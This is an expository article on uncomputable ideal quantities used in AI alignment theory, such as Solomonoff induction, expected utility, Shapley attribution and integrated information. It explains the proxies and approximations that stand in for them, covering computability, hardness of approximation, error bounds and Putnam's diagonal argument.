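# Ideal quantities that cannot be computed, and the proxies used for them in AI alignment

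## Ideal quantities, approximations and proxies

Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values, define several of their central concepts by quantities that nobody can compute, and four such ideals recur. Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction that gives every computable hypothesis some initial weight, with more for those with shorter programs, and updates the weights on evidence by Bayes' rule. Ideal expected utility is the average worth of an action over all its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and an ideal agent takes the action with the highest average. Exact causal attribution divides an output among its causes, for instance by Shapley values, which credit each input feature with its average marginal contribution over all orders of adding the features. Integrated information, written Φ, measures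 how much the cause-effect structure of a system exceeds that of its parts, and its proponents hold that it is the amount of consciousness the system has.

An ideal quantity is the quantity a definition names, whether or not anyone can compute it. Because the definition doesn't mention a method, researchers can check whether a method gets the quantity wrong. If "the influence of this training example" meant only "the output of this program", the program could never be wrong about it. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that people likewise need to fix the target of alignment in advance, because those who infer misalignment from bad outcomes after the fact can explain almost any failure that way. Ideals also let researchers prove theorems about a reasoner with unlimited computation without making assumptions about hardware or architecture. Some researchers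 expect more capable systems to come closer to such a reasoner than present ones do. But someone still has to show that conclusions about the ideal apply to a real machine, or that conclusions drawn from a measured number apply to the ideal.

### Ways of being out of reach

A quantity may have no value for the system in question, as with Φ for a human brain. The formula requires the probability of each next state given only the present state, but under the usual ways of dividing brains into parts and time steps, what happens next also depends on earlier states. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Integrated information theory* that the formula gives no output for brains, so a faster computer would not help.

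Other quantities are uncomputable, meaning that they have definite values but no program can compute them in every case. The standard example is whether a given program ever stops. Suppose a program T could decide, for any program, whether that program stops when given its own text. A programmer could then write a program D that takes a program's text, runs T on it, and then loops forever if T outputs "stops" and stops if T outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what T outputs, so T is wrong about D. Therefore no such T exists, however long it is allowed to run.

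Some uncomputable quantities are nevertheless limit-computable: a sequence of computed guesses converges on the right value, without any signal of how close the current guess is. Stopping is again the simplest case. Guess "runs for ever", start the program, and change the guess to "stops" if it does. For every program this procedure is right from some moment on, and it changes its guess at most once. Yet someone watching a program that has run for a year cannot tell whether the current guess is the final one. (Even this much is not always available. Whether a program stops on *every* possible input is a question that no sequence of computed guesses settles in general.)

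Other quantities can be computed, but apparently only in time that grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. In 3-SAT, the input is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations by "or", and the question is whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause true. A proposed assignment is quick to check, but finding one by brute force is slow because 100 variables allow about 10^30 assignments. 3-SAT is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, where "fast" means in time bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem. Counting the satisfying assignments is harder still than deciding whether one exists. It is the standard example of a #P-hard problem, where #P is the class of such counting problems.

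Calling a quantity of this sort "intractable" expresses a belief. Nobody had published a proof that NP-hard problems lack polynomial-time algorithms (the statement P≠NP) when the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put the chance that it is true at 96% in late November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, recalls earlier lowering his estimate from 97% to 95% after the refutation of a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on n variables, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic both released AI-found refutations in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also covers the counting problem. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed with an elementary proof of 18 pages, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. OpenAI's algorithm takes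 time of the order of 2 to the power n·log log n/√(log n), up to constants in the exponent and a polynomial factor, which is less than exponential but still far more than any polynomial. Lance Fortnow adds, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that the algorithm does not help with NP problems such as the travelling salesman, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables. So it is safer to read "intractable" as "believed to need more than polynomial time" than as "exponential".

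The permanent of a matrix has the same formula as the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Computing it exactly is #P-hard, so it is believed to have no efficient algorithm. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that no polynomial-size circuit that uses only additions and multiplications can compute it. This result does not rule out an efficient program that uses other operations. It raised Aaronson's confidence in P≠NP from 95% to 96%.

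### Hard even to approximate

A quantity that is intractable to compute exactly may still be easy to estimate. For example, the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones counts the ways to pair off two groups completely when only certain pairs are allowed. Since the early 2000s, there has been a randomised algorithm that estimates this count to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time. Other problems are hard even to approximate, and Max-Cut illustrates the point at which approximation becomes hard.

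Max-Cut is the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Assigning each point by a coin toss cuts half the links on average. An algorithm by Michel Goemans and David Williamson does much better, cutting on average at least 0.878 times as many links as the best split. It first solves an easier problem, giving each point a direction in a high-dimensional space so that the directions of linked points are as far apart as possible. It then divides the space in two with a random plane through the centre and groups the points by side.

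For decades nobody knew whether a better method could guarantee 900. The answer seemed to depend on a conjecture that Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, according to Quanta Magazine's *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018). In a unique game, each point in a network must take one of a fixed set of colours, and each link has a rule that allows exactly one colour at one end for each colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies all the rules, it is easy to find by trying each colour for one point and following the links. But Khot conjectured that, given enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell networks where some colouring satisfies nearly all the rules, say 99%, from networks where no colouring satisfies more than 1%.

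The unique games conjecture is now a theorem. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes the proof, which OpenAI released in October 2026 with a version that a computer can check. He explains that, for a range of optimisation problems, it is therefore NP-hard to do even slightly better than the relaxation technique behind the Goemans–Williamson algorithm. The same release contains a second proof for Max-Cut that does not use unique games. According to its abstract in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), approximating Max-Cut to within any fixed factor above the Goemans–Williamson constant is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method that guaranteed 900 links out of 1,000 on every network would therefore yield a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT.

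### Worst cases and particular systems

The words "on every network" matter in that result because hardness theorems concern the worst case over an infinite family of inputs, and the input somebody cares about may be an easy one. If a network splits into two groups with no links inside either, for example, the best cut is easy to find. Even for a harder network, the relaxed problem gives an upper limit on the best cut. If that limit is 1,010 links and the algorithm has found a cut of 1,000, the cut is within 1% of the best, and the 0.878 barrier doesn't apply to it. A single yes-or-no question about one system is always computable in the formal sense, because one of two trivial programs, one printing "yes" and the other "no", gives the right answer. The difficulty is finding out which program is correct.

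Großmann collects results on how hard it is to decide whether a system has a non-trivial alignment property over all its inputs. The problem is NP-hard for feed-forward neural networks and undecidable (no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case) for architectures that can run any program. He concludes that alignment "is not solvable", but grants that these are worst-case results and that restricted systems may be easier to verify. This concession considerably weakens his conclusion. The theorems count against a general-purpose checker that could certify any system, but a developer needs to certify only one system and can design it to be checkable. The theorems don't settle whether a system that is easy to check can also be capable enough to be worth building, which is an engineering question.

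A proof that a problem is easier than people thought may also change nothing for any input that exists. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the paper's own parameters to calculate how large an input must be before the new 3-SAT algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. For the faster of its two versions, the threshold is 2^131071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms.

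### Approximation and proxy

People who cannot compute an ideal quantity usually compute a substitute and report that. What they can conclude depends on how the substitute relates to the ideal. Barrett and colleagues distinguish approximations from proxies. For A to approximate B, both must be well defined, and there must be a way to put an upper limit on the difference between them. A substitute that does not meet these conditions is a proxy.

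Their example of an approximation is the path of a rocket. General relativity gives the most accurate path, Newton's theory gives nearly the same one, and physicists can bound the difference. Their example of a proxy is gross domestic product as a measure of living standards. Economists use GDP because it is practical and carries some information, but no formula, even in theory, connects it to the sum of anybody's well-being, so nobody can calculate its error. The problem is worse for a proxy for the Φ of a brain, because when Φ has no value, the proxy's error is undefined as well as unknown.

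The same number can be an approximation to one quantity and a proxy for another. Transfer entropy measures how much the past of one signal helps to predict another. Neuroscientists estimate it from recordings of electrical activity at the scalp, and Barrett and colleagues accept such an estimate as an approximation to the transfer entropy between the two recordings. The same estimate is only a proxy for the information passing between two regions of cortex, because there is no precise mathematical link between the scalp signal and what the neurons transmit. A proxy can also become an approximation while its value stays the same. Newton's predictions did so in 1915, when Einstein's theory made it possible to bound the difference between the two theories' predictions.

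The transfer entropy example does not quite fit the definition. The estimate is called an approximation because it converges on the true value as the amount of data goes to infinity, but convergence alone does not give a bound on the error. The guesses for a limit-computable quantity also converge, yet no one knows at any finite stage how far they are from the true value. Under the stricter standard, which requires a known bound for the value in hand, such a guess is a proxy until someone establishes a rate of convergence.

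A bound on an approximation's error is useful only if it is tight enough for the conclusion we want to draw. For example, one half is within 0.5 of every probability, but knowing this doesn't narrow down what the probability is.

### What an error bound supports

Suppose that every estimate lies within ε of the true value. How far that helps depends on the kind of conclusion.

| Conclusion wanted | Example | What the bound ε supports |
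|---|---|---|
| A value | What is the probability of failure? | The estimate, give or take ε |
| A threshold | Is that probability below 1%? | An answer, if the estimate is more than ε away from 1% |
| A ranking | Did this training example matter more than that one? | An answer, if the estimates differ by more than 2ε |
| A best option | Which action has the highest expected utility? | A choice that falls short of the best by at most 2ε |
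| A trend | Does the quantity rise as systems grow? | An answer for two sizes, if the estimated rise exceeds the two error bounds added together |

The ranking rule follows from the error bound ε. If A's estimate exceeds B's by more than 2ε, then A's estimate minus ε is greater than B's estimate plus ε. A's true value is at least the first of these and B's is at most the second, so A's true value is higher. For example, if ε is 3 and the estimates are 70 for A and 62 for B, then A's true value is at least 67 and B's is at most 65. If B's estimate were 66, the true values could be 67 for A and 69 for B, so either could be higher.

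Suppose every estimate is within ε of the true value. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the one that is truly best. A's true value is at least its estimate minus ε. That estimate is at least as high as B's, which is at least B's true value minus ε. So A is worth at most 2ε less than B, however many options there are. If ε is 3, the largest possible loss is 6, which occurs, for example, when options worth 67 and 73 are both estimated at 70 and the one worth 67 is chosen. Ratio bounds work similarly. If each estimate is between 0.878 times the true value and the true value itself, the option with the highest estimate is worth at least 0.878 times as much as the best one.

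Trends need more care because ε may grow with the size of the system. For example, suppose a quantity is 100 at every size, and a method's error can reach 1 for small systems, 10 for medium ones and 100 for large ones. Estimates of 100, 110 and 200 are then all within bounds, but they show a steep rise that does not exist. Applying the rule in the table shows that the rise may not be real, because the difference of 100 between the small and large estimates is less than the sum of their error bounds, 1 plus 100.

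All of these rules require a bound that holds for every option under comparison. Researchers who work with proxies seldom have one. Instead, they often have a correlation between the proxy and some trusted measurement on a set of test cases, and a high correlation does not justify using either the ranking rule or the rule for the best option.

If 100 options have true values 1, 2, ..., 100, and a proxy scores all of them correctly except the worst, which it scores at 101, the correlation between proxy and true value is 0.94. That would be considered excellent in most fields, yet choosing the option with the highest score selects the worst one. Even a large gap in scores doesn't guarantee that two options are ranked correctly, since the proxy scores the worst option 99 points above the option worth 2. With 1,000 options and the worst one scored at 1,001, the correlation rises to 0.994, but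 the worst option still has the highest score.

An error bound would have prevented the mistake. The largest error among the 100 options is 100 points, so only a gap of more than 200 would guarantee that the higher-scoring option is better, and no two scores are that far apart. The correlation does support a claim about typical cases, since the proxy orders a random pair of these options correctly 98% of the time. But picking the top score selects the option that the proxy overrates most, so the figure for random pairs doesn't apply to that choice.

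## Solomonoff induction and why no program can carry it out

Solomonoff induction can be defined in one line, but no program can compute its predictions to within any useful margin of error. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, as a general method for continuing a long sequence of symbols. He thought almost every problem of induction could take this form. Once weather records or laboratory results are encoded as zeros and ones, forecasting means giving a probability for the next bit. A predictor is a rule that gives this probability for every possible sequence of past bits.

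### From hypotheses to a universal prior

A hypothesis about a sequence of bits is a measure μ, which gives each finite string x the probability μ(x) that the sequence starts with x. The bit after x is either 0 or 1, so μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x), and the probability that it is 1 is μ(x1)/μ(x). For example, the hypothesis of a fair coin gives every string of n bits the probability 2^(−n). The hypothesis "all ones" gives probability 1 to each string of ones and 0 to every other string.

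Someone who doesn't know which hypothesis is right can average them. A Bayesian mixture gives each hypothesis a positive weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and assigns x the weighted average of their probabilities, ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + ... Suppose the fair coin has weight 0.99 and "all ones" has 0.01. After ten ones in a row, the coin contributes 0.99 × 2^(−10), or about 0.001, and "all ones" still contributes 0.01. "All ones" now has 91% of the weight, and the mixture predicts another 1 with probability 96%. Dividing ξ(x1) by ξ(x) gives this prediction directly, so updating by Bayes' rule needs no separate step.

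Solomonoff proposed including every computable hypothesis. There are infinitely many, but each has a program, which is a finite string, so each can have a positive weight without the total exceeding 1. The weights come from imagining a universal machine that reads coin tosses as its program. The chance that the first 20 tosses spell out a particular 20-bit program is 2^(−20). Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, split each input to the machine into a code that picks out a hypothesis and the random bits that the hypothesis uses. Summing over the random bits gives the hypothesis's probability for x, multiplied by 2 to the minus length of its code. Each extra bit of code therefore halves the starting weight. No code is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1 and the machine can tell where each code ends.

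### The regret bound

Theorists usually compare predictors by their log loss. If a predictor gave probability p to the bit that occurred, its loss is −log p, with logarithms to base 2. The loss is 0 bits if p was 1, 1 bit if p was 1/2, and 3.3 bits if p was 1/10. The probabilities given to the successive bits of a string x multiply to μ(x), so the losses add up to −log μ(x).

No term in the mixture is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one term: ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x). This property is called domination. Taking −log of both sides gives

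−log ξ(x) ≤ −log μ(x) + (−log w).

The left side is the mixture's total loss on x, and −log μ(x) is the hypothesis's total loss. The mixture's regret, which is its total loss minus the hypothesis's, is therefore at most −log w bits for every hypothesis in the mixture and strings of any length.

For a hypothesis with a 20-bit program, w is 2^(−20) and −log w is 20. If the hypothesis predicts every bit correctly and with certainty, its loss is zero, so the mixture loses at most 20 bits over the entire infinite sequence. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 20 times. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a related bound: the probabilities that the mixture gives to wrong bits add up to at most ln(1/w), here 13.9. Hypotheses that involve chance obey the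 same regret bound. If such a hypothesis generates the data, the mixture's predictions converge to its probabilities with probability 1.

The guarantee only bounds the mixture's loss relative to that of each hypothesis, so if every hypothesis with a short program predicts a sequence badly, the mixture may too. A specialised predictor can also beat the mixture on a particular sequence. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the example of all zeros, on which a predictor that always predicts zero has no loss and the mixture has some. For a hypothesis whose program is a million bits long, the bound allows a million bits of extra loss, as much as coin-tossing would incur on a million-bit sequence. The bound therefore guarantees nothing useful until the sequence is longer than the program. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) attaches the same condition to the classical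 result.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to define how strongly any evidence confirms any hypothesis. Putnam required such a system to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no system can do both. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short version of the proof, which takes any computable predictor and constructs a computable sequence on which that predictor keeps failing.

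Each bit of the sequence is computed by running the predictor on the bits before it. If the predictor gives 1 a probability above 1/2, the next bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1.

Laplace's rule, for example, predicts a 1 with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s ones in n bits. Suppose each bit is 1 if the rule gives 1 a probability of at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The rule starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 1. The probability rises to 2/3, so the second bit is 0. It returns to 1/2, so the third bit is 1, and then rises to 3/5, so the fourth is 0. Laplace's rule never learns the resulting sequence, 101010..., although it is about the simplest pattern after a constant sequence.

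A better predictor would predict the alternation, but then the construction would produce a different sequence. Any predictor assigns each actual bit of the sequence built against it a probability of at most 1/2, so its total log loss after n bits is at least n bits. Because the predictor is computable, a program can compute the sequence by running the predictor and choosing the less probable bit each time. That program is only slightly longer than the predictor's own. The hypothesis that predicts this sequence with certainty has zero loss, so the predictor's regret against it grows without limit.

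The mixture over all computable measures has bounded regret against each of them, so it cannot be computable. No program can list exactly the hypotheses it needs, because some programs never finish calculating the probabilities they are supposed to give. The halting problem implies that no program can remove all of these while keeping all the others.

Putnam believed that scientific practice escapes his diagonal argument. Scientists propose hypotheses and use the earliest proposal that still fits all the data, so they will settle on any true computable hypothesis that somebody proposes. Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that the weak point is the supply of proposals. A Bayesian who receives the same proposals from outside will also converge on the truth. If the supply counts as part of the method, the method is either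 uncomputable or bound to miss some computable pattern. Putnam's result therefore limits all methods of prediction, not just Carnap's.

### Letting in programs that stall

Solomonoff's paper contained another approach, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970. In this approach, the machine reads a stream of random bits and writes output bits that it can never erase. The approach includes programs that stall, meaning that they write a few bits and then run forever without writing another.

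Suppose a small machine has three programs. Program 0 writes 1111..., program 10 writes 101010..., and program 11 writes a single 1 and stalls. If coin tosses supply the input bits, the output always starts with 1, continues to 11 with probability 1/2, and continues to 10 with probability 1/4. The remaining 1/4 is the probability of running the program that stalls. A semimeasure is a function like this one, in which the probabilities of a string's two continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string itself.

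In the modern definition, the universal prior M(x) is the probability that a universal machine's output starts with x when its input is coin tosses. A program can approach M(x) by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(−length) whenever one writes x, without counting that program's extensions again. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x). A function that some program can approach from below in this way is called semi-computable.

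A program can list all the semi-computable semimeasures, because it can list every machine of this type without checking which ones stall. A mixture over the whole list dominates everything on it and is itself semi-computable, so it belongs to the class it dominates. Putnam's argument rules this out for computable measures. Wood and colleagues prove that these mixtures and the priors defined by coin tosses are the same functions, except for their value on the empty string.

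The missing probability is hard to interpret. Some researchers read it as the chance that the sequence, or the universe, ends. Sterkenburg objects that a binary sequence could encode such an ending. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that removing the gap also makes M harder to compute. Rescaling M so that the two continuations add up properly gives a function that is no longer semi-computable, though it is still limit-computable. If the programs that stall are excluded instead, the result is not even limit-computable for some universal machines.

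### Predictions that converge without a signal

A forecaster needs the conditional probability M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of both parts of this fraction rise during the computation. Suppose that after a day the programs found so far give M(x) = 0.010 and M(x1) = 0.008, so the predicted probability of a 1 is 80%. On the second day, the computation finds several programs that continue x with a 0. They raise the estimate of M(x) to 0.020, and the prediction drops to 40%. Programs found later raise the two estimates to 0.036 and 0.024, and the prediction goes back up to 67%.

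Leike and Hutter proved that no cleverer procedure can approach these predictions steadily from below. Sterkenburg found a shorter proof, which adapts Putnam's construction:

1. Suppose a program could produce rising estimates that converge to M's probability for a 1. Whenever that probability is above 1/2, the estimates eventually pass 1/2 as well, so a search can confirm it.
2. Search the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on in parallel for one after which M gives another 1 more than 1/2. The search must succeed, because the sequence of all ones is computable and M's predictions converge on every computable sequence.
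3. Put a 0 after that string. Then search in the same way among its continuations by further ones, put a 0 at the next confirmed place, and repeat for ever.

The resulting sequence is computable, so M should come to predict it almost perfectly. But the sequence has infinitely many zeros, and at each one M assigns a probability above 1/2 to a 1. The supposed program therefore cannot exist, and M's predictions are only limit-computable.

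A similar argument shows that no program can guarantee a smaller error in approximating M's predictions on all strings than one that always answers "one half", which is never wrong by more than 0.5. Suppose a program computed M's predictions with an error of at most 0.4 on every string. We could use it to build a sequence as before, always choosing the bit to which the program gives a probability of at most 1/2. M would then give each bit of this sequence a probability of at most 0.9. But the sequence is computable, so M's probabilities for its bits must approach 1, which is a contradiction. Any error limit below 0.5 leads to the same contradiction.

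The computation does provide bounds on M(x) for a single string x. A program that has already written something incompatible with x will never contribute to M(x), so the weight of such programs gives an upper bound. But other programs have not yet written enough bits to be classified, and some never will. The gap between the lower and upper bounds can therefore shrink for a while and then stop far from zero. An observer cannot tell whether the remaining programs are slow or permanently stalled, so the current prediction is a proxy for the ideal one, however long the machine has run.

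### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so M depends on the choice of universal machine. The usual defence is the invariance theorem, which concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. For any two universal machines of the standard kind, the two complexities of a string differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string. This is because the first machine can run any program for the second with an interpreter placed in front of it, so the shortest program on the first machine is longer by at most the interpreter's length. The same holds the other way round. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates the theorem with LISP and Python.

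Andrei Kolmogorov expected that complexities measured on different "reasonable" machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports that he therefore thought the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would be practically unique. A few hundred bits are a small part of the length of a novel, but they matter far more in a prior, where a difference of 100 bits in program length changes a hypothesis's weight by a factor of 2^100, about 10^30.

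The theorem bounds the difference for all strings once the two machines are fixed. If the string is chosen first, the difference can be arbitrarily large, because someone can build a machine that gives that string a very short program. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a construction of this kind. Let s be a string of a million random bits, and let U be an ordinary universal machine, on which the shortest program for s is about a million bits long. Define V as a machine that outputs s when its program starts with 0, and otherwise drops the initial 1 and runs the rest on U. V is also universal, and every program for U needs only one extra bit to run on V, but the complexity of s on V is one bit.

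The two machines also lead to very different predictions. Suppose that the predictor based on U treats the bits of s as coin tosses. After the first 20 bits of s, it still gives even odds on the next one, while the predictor based on V offers about two million to one that s will continue. If the sequence departs from s at that point, V's predictor loses 21 bits at once. Even so, its total loss is only about one bit more than that of U's predictor, because it lost about one bit on the first 20 and its rival lost 20. Both predictors satisfy the regret bound, so the bound gives no reason to prefer U. (For AIXI, the agent built on such a prior, Leike and Hutter note that too little exploration can keep it from ever overcoming the prior's bias.)

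### A gold standard, or no universal method

In 1997 Solomonoff wrote that algorithmic probability "can serve as a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems", and in *Algorithmic Probability* he maintained that its incomputability does not hinder practical prediction. Bounding the running time of the programs gives a computable approximation, which converges to the original definition as the bound goes to infinity.

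Rathmanner and Hutter also argue that the universal prior has an advantage in confirming generalisations. Under Laplace's rule, after seeing 1,000 black ravens in a population of a million, the probability that all of them are black is still only 0.1%. If "all ravens are black" starts with half the prior weight, the same evidence raises its probability to 99.9%. A statistician would normally have to decide which generalisations to give such special weight, whereas the universal prior gives some to every computable one.

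Sterkenburg draws the opposite conclusion, that there is no universal method of prediction. The ideal predictor would be at least as good, up to a constant, as any method people could use, but people couldn't use it. Allowing limit-computable methods doesn't help, because Putnam's construction also works at that level and at every higher one. Stopping the computation early doesn't help either. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which must fail on some computable sequence, and if no program could decide, nobody has a procedure to follow.

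In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Neth also argues that advice to approximate the ideal gives almost no guidance. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal machine and time limit. Defenders could insist on a natural machine, but they would need an argument from outside the theory, which gives no reason to prefer one universal machine over another. Neth also argues that they cannot rely on different approximations eventually agreeing.

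Sterkenburg is right that no computable predictor is universal. But the ideal can still serve as a gold standard for showing that a system falls short. If a system's total loss on some sequence exceeds that of a 20-bit predictor by more than 20 bits, the system has done worse than the ideal on that sequence, and anyone can check this without computing M. Passing this test against even a thousand predictors doesn't show that the system is close to the ideal, because some other short program might still beat it.

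The regret bound requires only that the mixture dominate each of its hypotheses. If a program can list a set of hypotheses and calculate their predictions, it can compute a mixture over them that loses at most −log w bits more than any hypothesis on the list, where w is that hypothesis's prior weight. Putnam's construction then produces a computable sequence that no hypothesis on the list predicts well.

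## Computable predictors that stand in for Solomonoff induction

A computer can carry out a limited version of Solomonoff induction by running only programs up to a certain length and stopping each one after a certain number of steps. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) defines this version with three limits: L on a program's length, s on its steps and n on its output. The truncated prior of a string x is the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs within the limits whose output starts with x. It never exceeds the universal prior M(x), but it takes a lot of computation. A machine that performs a billion steps a second would need about 70 years to run each of the roughly two trillion bit strings of up to 40 bits for a million steps, and every extra bit of length doubles the time.

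### What a time limit preserves

The truncated predictor still has a regret bound, but only against programs within its limits. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proves this for a learner that predicts a yes-or-no label for each input, such as whether a photograph shows a dog. The learner gives equal weight to all bit strings of a fixed length, say 100 bits. A program that needs only 20 bits leaves the other 80 free, so 2^80 of the 2^100 strings implement it, and it gets 2^(−20) of the weight. Short programs therefore get more weight without an explicit preference for them. The learner's expected total loss is at most that of any program within the limits, plus that program's length in bits. The bound holds for inputs from any source, so later photographs need not resemble earlier ones.

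If the true source of the labels takes too long to run, the learner can only match the best fast substitute. Suppose a fast program of 500 bits loses on average 0.01 bits more per label than the true source would. Over a million labels, the bound on the learner's extra loss includes 500 bits for finding that program and 10,000 bits for the program's own errors, and the second term grows with the number of labels. The bound for the untruncated predictor has no such growing term. Bushnaq observes that people predict much of the world well with feasible amounts of computation, but doesn't know why.

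A speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, penalises slow programs gradually instead of cutting them off. One common form divides each program's weight by the number of steps it needs to produce the observed string. A 20-bit program that needs 2^30 steps then has the same weight as a 40-bit program that needs 2^10 steps. On a long sequence, even the program that generates the sequence loses weight as its steps add up. At one step per bit, its weight after a million bits is a million times smaller, which adds about 20 bits to the regret bound. If the number of steps doubles with every bit of output, the bound grows by one bit each time, and the guarantee is no better than for predicting each bit by tossing a coin.

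### Networks trained on the output of random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran random programs on a small universal machine, recorded the outputs, and trained neural networks to predict each symbol from the ones before it. The trained networks then make predictions without running any programs.

Training of this kind pushes a network towards the predictions of a Bayesian mixture. Suppose 75% of the training sequences that begin with 0110 continue with a 1. The network minimises its expected log loss by giving 1 a probability of 75% at that point. The truncated prior gives the same probability, because it weights each program by its probability of being sampled. A network with the lowest possible loss would therefore reproduce the truncated prior's predictions. The proof assumes that the network can represent these predictions and that training finds them, which Grau-Moya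 and colleagues call unrealistic.

Most random bit strings make dull programs, so the team also sampled from a distribution that yielded 137 times as many interesting ones. They prove that, under mild conditions, any such distribution gives the universal prior of some other universal machine, so choosing the distribution also means choosing the machine.

The team could compare the networks with a known optimum on data from variable-order Markov sources. In these sources, the probabilities for the next symbol depend on a varying number of preceding symbols, and an algorithm called context tree weighting computes the best possible Bayesian predictions. The largest transformers and LSTMs (two types of network) predicted as well as this algorithm on 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols. The LSTMs also predicted well on sequences four times as long. Large transformers trained on program outputs transferred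 some of what they had learned to other tasks.

The Markov result is good evidence that ordinary training can find a Bayesian mixture over simple hypotheses. Nobody can run the same comparison against M, so the network trained on program outputs remains a proxy for it. The loss may fall as the network grows, but this doesn't show how far the network's predictions still are from M's.

### Neth's dilemma

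Critics of Solomonoff induction object that its predictions depend on the choice of universal machine and that nobody can compute them. Defenders answer the first objection by saying that predictors on different machines converge, with probability 1, on data from any computable source. They answer the second by saying that people can compute approximations. Neth's dilemma is that defenders cannot give both answers, because the approximations need not converge. According to Sterkenburg, this is because no computable approximation keeps the ideal's guarantee of eventually predicting every computable sequence.

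Suppose the shortest program for some sequence z takes 30 bits on machine U and 50 bits on machine V. Both full predictors learn z, and V's regret bound is only 20 bits higher. If both are limited to programs of at most 40 bits, U's predictor still learns z, but V's has no program for it. If nothing else within its limits fits, V's predictor may give even odds on every bit, in which case more data will not make the two predictors agree.

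Raising V's limit to 50 bits fixes this case. More generally, Bushnaq shows that a truncated learner on a second machine can match one on the first, to within the number of bits needed to describe the first machine, if it has enough extra time and memory. But by Putnam's diagonal argument, the enlarged predictor still fails on another computable sequence, which a rival might predict. Defenders could accept only approximations that fail on the same sequences, but they would then rule out some computable patterns before seeing any data, which the universal prior was meant to avoid.

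One response is that an agent's real beliefs are those of the uncomputable prior and that approximations are just tools for reporting them. Neth replies that a physical system can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior. Its actual prior would then be whichever approximation it runs.

Sterkenburg also points out that the freedom to choose a machine lets any computable predictor count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. For example, someone can build a universal machine on which every code of up to 40 bits stands for Laplace's rule and longer codes handle everything else. If the Solomonoff predictor for this machine is truncated at 40 bits, it is identical to Laplace's rule. Calling a method an approximation of Solomonoff induction is therefore uninformative until someone names the machine and bounds the distance between the method and that machine's Solomonoff predictor.

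### What a small average error guarantees

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, assume that a learned predictor does nearly as well as an ideal one on the training distribution, and work out what follows. In their setting, training picks an environment, meaning a source of sequences, with probability equal to its prior weight w, and then draws a sequence from it. The ideal predictor ξ is the Bayesian mixture with the same weights. If the weights halve with each extra bit of an environment's complexity, ξ is a Solomonoff predictor. The learned predictor ρ has an expected total log loss at most η bits higher than that of ξ on the training distribution. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ρ from ξ.

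To score a predictor in one particular environment, Li and Teng add up its squared errors. At each step they take the difference between the true and the predicted probability of every symbol, square it and sum. Giving even odds on a bit that is certain to be 1, for example, adds 1/4 for each of the two symbols, or 1/2 in all. They prove that in every environment of weight w

total expected squared error of ρ ≤ 1.1 × (log(1/w) + η/w),

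where 1.1 is rounded and the logarithm is to base 2. The ideal predictor has only the first term. Suppose η is 0.01 bits and w is 2^(−20), about one in a million. The first term is 20, and the second, the penalty for approximating, is about 10,500.

The penalty is so large because η limits only the average loss across training sequences. One training sequence in 1,048,576 comes from this environment, so a predictor could incur 10,486 extra bits of loss on each of those sequences and raise its average loss by just 0.01 bits.

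Li and Teng also show that nobody can improve the bound by more than a constant factor. They construct a predictor that spends its whole error allowance in one place:

1. Take an environment that always outputs the same sequence z, and choose a beginning y of z to which the mixture gives a small probability q.
2. Copy all the mixture's predictions except those for the next N bits of z after y. For these, give even odds.
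3. A changed prediction matters only if the sequence has started with y, which happens with probability q, and it then adds at most one bit of expected loss. The total cost is at most qN bits, so N can be as large as η/q.
4. In the environment that outputs z, every changed prediction comes up, and each adds 1/2 to the squared error.

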